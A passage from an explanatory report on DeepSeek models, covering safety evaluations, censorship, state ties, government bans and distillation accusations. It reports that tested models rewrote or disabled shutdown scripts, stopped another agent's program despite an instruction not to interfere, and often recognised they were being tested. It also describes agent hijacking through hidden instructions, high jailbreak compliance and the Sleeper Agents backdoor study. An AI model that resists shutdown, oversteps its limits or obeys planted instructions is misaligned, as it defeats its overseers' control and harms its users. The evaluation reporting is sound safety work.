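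The range is wide partly because the two companies price tokens differently. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75, but $0.0145 for cached input, against OpenAI's $0.075. Its output tokens were also cheaper, at $3.48 against $4.50. V4 Pro's price therefore tends to compare best on jobs where the model rereads the same material many times.

### Objections to CAISI's studies

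Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's 2025 study "a political hit piece disguised as science." Hartford makes uncensored open models and so has a stake in the argument, but some of the objections are reasonable. The Trump administration's AI plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST announced the results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". Some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders could not reproduce the results. Hartford also complained that CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the model locally, which does not.

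Two of Hartford's other objections are weaker. Hartford wrote that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open. Hartford is right that Meta's Llama and France's Mistral were missing. Hartford also wrote that CAISI gave no method for its cost comparison. But according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the full report explains why CAISI paired V3.1 with a small American model and acknowledges the limits of that pairing.

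The V4 Pro study addresses some of this criticism. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Publishing the private tests would let outsiders check the results but would also let developers train on the questions. The best sign of good faith is probably that CAISI included the cost result, which favoured DeepSeek and which an agency writing propaganda would have had good reason to leave out.

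### How well do the safeguards hold?

CAISI's 2025 study tested two kinds of attack, one of which was agent hijacking. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. CAISI ran agents in a simulated workplace and measured how often they followed the hidden instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model sent none.

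The other attack was jailbreaking, which uses a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. When CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American models responded to 8%. Fortune (2025) reported a similar result from an earlier, smaller test of the original R1, in which researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts and R1 failed to block any of them.

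DeepSeek judged its own model less harshly in *DeepSeek-R1*, rating R1's built-in safety as "moderate" and comparable to that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It said safety was much better with the company's external filter, which looks for listed keywords and then has V3 review the conversation. This does not really contradict CAISI's findings, because CAISI ran the weights without the filter and compared them with newer American models. DeepSeek's rating could be fair and R1 could still be easy to misuse.

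The May 2026 study of V4 Pro contained no security or censorship results, but two months later CAISI included V4 in its security tests as a comparison for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it probably more resistant than the other open-weight models, including V4, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). That weakens Hartford's argument that poor resistance comes with open models. In early December 2026, NIST's list of publications showed no study of a DeepSeek model after V4 Pro.

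*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the American research group FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request but complied in 98–100% of cases under attack.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to test the finished August version of V4 Pro. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It compares the August version with the April preview and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and OpenAI.

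Concordia AI found the August version much safer than the preview, and less capable of causing harm than the strongest open or closed models in all five areas. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and could help with laboratory troubleshooting. DeepSeek's newer models may not have these limits. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that in October Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked DeepSeek second overall and first among open models in a cybersecurity test. The ranked model was probably V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek had updated on 17 October.

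The safeguards were still fragile. When Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, which are protections placed around the model, raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open models. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails or retrain it to stop refusing. For an open-weight model, low scores for dangerous capability are therefore more reassuring than good refusals, because users can't easily add ability the model lacks.

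DeepSeek's December risk policy requires tests of the unfiltered model. Stan (2026) noted in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent also brought in outside safety firms in November to test its Hy4 model before release. Concordia AI published its assessment more than three months after DeepSeek released V4 Pro, too late to affect the decision to release it.

### Do the models resist being shut down?

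Concordia AI also gave V4 Pro tasks during which a script was due to shut the model down. V4 Pro rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The model was otherwise poor at copying itself, improving itself or acting secretly over long periods.

Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations on the October version of V4.1 Flash and found similar behaviour. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun AI explicitly instructed it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

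That drop suggests the model wasn't trying to protect itself, since a model that cared about its own survival would presumably resist an explicit instruction too. Fangcun AI's explanation, that the model's push to finish the job can override caution, fits the numbers better. But instructions don't always work. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun AI had told it not to interfere with that agent.

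The models may also behave differently outside tests. Concordia AI checked its logs and found that V4 Pro often recognised that it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark. The 40% figure could be too high for real use if the model treated the script as a puzzle to solve, or too low if it behaved better because it suspected a test.

### Censorship in the app and in the weights

DeepSeek's app avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A technical standard from February 2024 made these rules testable by requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should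 answer. The second limit discourages developers from blocking every question about China.

A company can meet such rules with filters around the model, with training that changes the model itself, or with both. Downloading the weights removes DeepSeek's filters but leaves the effects of training. The rules do not require DeepSeek to censor weights that people run abroad, but training a separate model for users abroad would be extra work, which is probably why the downloaded weights are still censored. The US House Select Committee on China (2025) alleged that the model covertly manipulates information in accordance with Chinese law.

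To measure how much censorship remains in the weights, CAISI asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. It checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives and found four times as many from DeepSeek's models as from the American ones. The rates are lower than that ratio may suggest. TechRepublic reports that V3.1's rate in one dataset was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

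In December 2025 CAISI used a larger set of questions and found that R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese. It was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These results are not directly comparable with CAISI's earlier figures because the questions had changed.

*R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, assembled 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and other developers' models answered. Because the prompts were selected this way, they show which subjects R1 avoids but not how often it censors political questions in general. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight models and measured how much each model's answers differed from the others'. R1 differed more than the comparison models in all ten categories. On 100 sensitive questions about American politics, no model stood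 out. This partly answers Hartford's complaint that CAISI had looked only for Chinese bias, although most of the comparison models were Western and may share biases that this method would miss.

A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not differ from the other models on the Chinese questions. This is surprising because, if the censorship is in the weights, a copy of those weights should show it too. Perhaps Amazon's service formats prompts differently or adds its own instructions, since fairly small changes in how a host runs a model can change its refusals. Test results from one copy of R1 therefore may not apply to others.

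Developers have also removed much of the censorship deliberately. Some retrained R1 on factual answers to questions it had avoided, as the American company Perplexity did for a version called R1 1776. Others edited or removed the parameters most closely linked to the refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that both approaches reduced political refusals while keeping most of the model's reasoning ability. It concludes that the censorship goes deeper than a surface layer over a neutral model but is not permanent. Removing it still takes expertise and computing power, so most people who download R1 will get the version DeepSeek trained.

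The training may also affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt mentioned nothing sensitive, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to do this. A more likely cause is that training R1 to react badly to certain subjects also affected its coding.

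An ordinary coding benchmark would miss this because its tasks don't mention Tibet. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned more generally that their behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. No one appears to have published a similar test of V4 or V4.1, or a thorough study of how far either model censors political questions.

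## How have China and foreign governments treated DeepSeek?

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang Wenfeng spoke at a meeting in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions on the government's annual work report. The invitation must have gone out before anyone knew how the world would react to R1, so officials already thought DeepSeek mattered. On 17 February Liang attended a televised meeting between President Xi Jinping and the heads of China's best-known private companies, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The meetings show official favour, but not that the state had paid for or directed R1's development. High-Flyer had provided about $420 million in initial funding.

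### Adoption in China

Chinese organisations began using R1 within weeks. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI digital employees" built on DeepSeek's models to handle paperwork. Tencent tested R1 in the search function of WeChat, its messaging app, and carmakers such as BYD and Geely announced that they would put it in their vehicles. In April 2025 an article in the medical journal JAMA reported that more than 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek and warned that they were adopting it too fast, because the models can give plausible but wrong answers. Official approval surely encouraged some of this adoption, but R1 was also free, good at Chinese, and able to run on an organisation's own servers, which matters a great deal to a hospital with confidential records.

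The Chinese military was also interested in DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen tenders from the People's Liberation Army in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. The State Department official who accused DeepSeek of helping the military said the company was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and its suppliers. These records are good evidence that the army wants the models, but weak evidence that DeepSeek helps it, because anyone can download the weights without the company's involvement. The US government has published no other evidence for the official's further claim that DeepSeek willingly supports military and intelligence work.

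In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about technical help that Nvidia had given DeepSeek. Nvidia said it wanted to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel", in which developers who build on its chips attract more developers. The chairman acknowledged that there had been no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped DeepSeek.

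Closer attention from the state has probably also brought restrictions. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. It also reported that provincial officials were screening investors who wanted to meet the company. A company might hold passports to protect its own trade secrets, so the report doesn't establish who ordered the travel limits.

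In October 2026, Beijing also proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, according to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for new open-source releases. DeepSeek could therefore keep publishing weights under the draft, but it might need the state's permission first for some models.

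DeepSeek's success also changed what its Chinese rivals released. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued that closed models were better, announced in February 2025 that it would open its next Ernie model, and did so on 30 June. Moonshot AI and Zhipu published the weights of strong models in July. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen weights since 2023, so DeepSeek did not start the practice. But after R1, a Chinese developer that charged for a closed model had to explain why customers shouldn't use a free one of similar quality, and it would have faced that pressure without any government instruction.

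### Outside money

In 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem. Two years later the company raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside round, from investors including Tencent, CATL and China's national AI fund, which the state set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. A second round of about 100 billion yuan followed in the autumn, bringing the total to roughly $22 billion. DeepSeek also plans to list its shares in Shanghai. V3's reported training cost was only $5.6 million, so raising this much makes sense only if the company plans to buy or build much more computing power.

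The national fund's investment is the clearest financial tie between DeepSeek and the central government. It gives the state an interest in the company's success and probably better information about its plans. Whether it also gives the state control depends on the size of the stake, board seats and any veto rights. Before the first funding round, Liang controlled DeepSeek through a partnership that officially owned 99% of it, and selling a minority of the shares would not necessarily have ended his control. Tencent and CATL are private companies, and Tencent had a commercial reason to invest because it already used DeepSeek's models in its products.

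The second round is weaker evidence of state involvement than its size might suggest, because large private investors also had good reason to want shares before a listing. The choice of Shanghai is weak evidence too, since a Chinese AI company under American suspicion could hardly list in New York. But Chinese regulators have to approve a Shanghai listing, which gives them influence over its timing. The company would also have to name its main shareholders and disclose government subsidies in its prospectus, so the listing may settle some of these questions.

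### What privacy regulators decided

Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany all objected to DeepSeek's handling of personal data, but on different legal grounds.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what data it collected, where it stored them and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, and the authority does not appear to have lifted its order since.

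South Korea's case ended differently because DeepSeek cooperated. The company suspended downloads on 15 February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, but people who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security. It stopped sending the prompts on 10 April and revised its privacy policy. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

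Germany's objection is much harder to satisfy. The GDPR allows a company to send personal data outside the EU only if the data will have comparable protection there. Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek had not shown this for China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain data from companies. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to meet the requirement, stop the transfers or withdraw the app. It did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act required the two companies to assess her report but let them decide whether to remove the app. DeepSeek cannot change Chinese law, so a better consent form would not answer her objection. It would probably have to keep European users' data out of China.

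### Bans on government devices

Other governments told their own staff not to use DeepSeek. Taiwan barred public agencies from using it at the end of January 2025, and on 4 February Australia ordered its removal from all government systems and devices. South Korea restricted it on government computers that month over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The Dutch government barred civil servants from using the app under a policy on countries with an "offensive cyber program", according to Introl's *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount*. Czechia banned it across its state administration in July 2025.

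In the United States, the Navy and NASA were among the first agencies to tell employees not to use DeepSeek, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted it on state devices within about three weeks of R1's release. Virginia's order also applies to contractors who use state equipment and to anyone on a state-run wireless network, including visitors on guest Wi-Fi, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to impose similar restrictions.

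None of these governments appears to have withdrawn its ban, including South Korea, where the public got the app back in April 2025.

Congress moved more slowly. Two members of the House introduced a bill on 6 February 2025 to remove DeepSeek from federal systems. The first federal statute aimed at the company came that December as part of the annual defence act and covers only the intelligence agencies' national security systems. It allows exceptions for national security purposes and research, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to write the first standards.

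### The US federal order of 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the ban to civilian federal agencies. Its Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 has a release date of 24 July 2026, but the department disclosed it only in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 20 October.

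The order was issued under a 2018 law that lets the government exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. An interagency council reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS can then act for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The DHS order therefore leaves out national security systems.

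Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove those they already have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that an agency could ask for an exception within 60 days if it had a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides on these requests. The 60 days, if counted from 24 July, ended on 22 September. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) pointed out that this was before the public could read the order. A supplier that learned of the order in October would then have been too late to ask an agency to seek an exception for its product.

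DHS gave several reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to enter private companies' systems. Creating an account gives the company personal information and may let it track the user's device. Prompts from officials or contractors could carry sensitive data to China. DHS also cited outside research that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone app, and wrote that the models themselves may contain malware. EconoTimes notes that DHS did not say that anyone had breached federal data or that Chinese authorities had obtained any.

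Nearly all of these reasons concern services that DeepSeek runs itself, but the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) also notes this mismatch. The phrase clearly seems to include a program that sends its users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, and it probably includes an American product that runs V3's weights in an American data centre. It is hard to know whether it includes a small model trained on R1's answers, which contains none of R1's parameters, though its maker arguably developed it using DeepSeek. The same goes for ordinary software that a programmer wrote with V4's help, or a rival model trained with one of DeepSeek's published methods. On the broadest reading, the order could cover products whose makers barely know that DeepSeek is involved.

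Enforcement will be difficult even on a narrower reading. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called third-party products a major tracking challenge, since a supplier need not advertise which model it uses. The law's first order, against the software company Acronis in 2025, offers little guidance. The National Law Review found that it was still unclear afterwards what counted as prohibited "use" by a contractor. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek unless a government contract restricts it.

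Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' legitimate rights. The headline of Chan's article attributes this reply to DeepSeek, but the company had not responded to a request for comment. Trump and Xi were due to meet in mid-November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and AI was expected to be on the agenda. DHS does not appear to have changed the order since. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

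### Does the data-security argument apply to the weights?

The argument is strong for DeepSeek's app and website. DeepSeek discloses in its privacy policy that users' prompts go to servers in China, and users abroad have no practical way to find out who reads them there. DeepSeek's early security was also poor. In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. NowSecure, whose research DHS cited, found that the iPhone app sent some data without encryption, so others on the same network could read it.

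An organisation that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines does not have to send prompts anywhere else. The model file is a table of numbers and has no means of contacting DeepSeek. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that employees could not use DeepSeek's app, although Microsoft was offering R1 to customers on its own cloud. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning, which led to the country's ban, likewise exempted DeepSeek's open models if they ran locally without contacting the company's servers.

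Running the weights locally still carries some risk. DeepSeek publishes them in a format that holds only numbers, so loading the file should not run hidden code, and the malware warning in the DHS order is unconvincing for the weights. But software installed alongside them can contain malware. In January 2025 someone uploaded two packages with names resembling DeepSeek's to the main repository for Python software, and they stole passwords and keys from developers who installed them. DeepSeek was not involved, but an organisation that wants to use its model has to avoid such packages.

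A more serious possibility is a backdoor in the model's behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. No one has shown that DeepSeek built in such a backdoor, and CrowdStrike thought the extra flaws it found in code written by R1 were probably accidental. But no one can yet rule out a backdoor by inspecting the model's 671 billion parameters.

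The weak resistance to hijacking that CAISI measured probably matters more, because a hijacked agent with internet access could send data out even when the model runs on the organisation's own servers. Limiting what the agent can access reduces this risk, as it does for agents built on any model. Running the model locally therefore removes the main reason for the bans but leaves good reasons to test it before giving it important work. A government might reasonably choose a blanket ban anyway because it is simpler to enforce, but DHS did not make that argument.

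### The distillation accusations

American developers accuse DeepSeek of training its models on their models' outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of this. Bloomberg reported that in late 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been getting around its restrictions by sending requests through other companies' services. It did not publicly say how much they had taken.

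That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed just over 150,000 of these, or about 1%, to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude in some requests to write out the reasoning behind an answer and in others to grade answers against a set of criteria. The grades would give DeepSeek a reward for reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing.

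The US government then made the same accusation. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the White House's technology adviser called the practice "malicious exploitation". On 8 September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny reports that the agencies put the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Saying that the Chinese government likely knew of the practice is a much weaker claim than saying that it directed it. The DHS order does not cite the advisory.

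The public evidence consists mainly of the accusers' descriptions. Anthropic said it had used IP addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata to trace accounts, in some cases to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check this without the logs. The companies have a fair reason to withhold them, since publishing them would expose customers' data and help others avoid detection, but they also compete with DeepSeek. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government all make similar accusations, which makes the claims somewhat more credible, though the government may have relied partly on the companies' data.

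In material published with the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that V3's web data contained AI-written text. The denial covers only R1 and predates the 2026 accusations. Beijing has dismissed the American claims, as Chan reported.

Even if the accusations are true, distillation can explain only part of DeepSeek's success. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's main training run. R1-Zero learned from answers that a program had checked, and OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, o1, hid its full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. But smaller amounts of data can matter a lot in the later stages of training. R1's third stage used only about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges with a stronger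 model could noticeably improve a successor.
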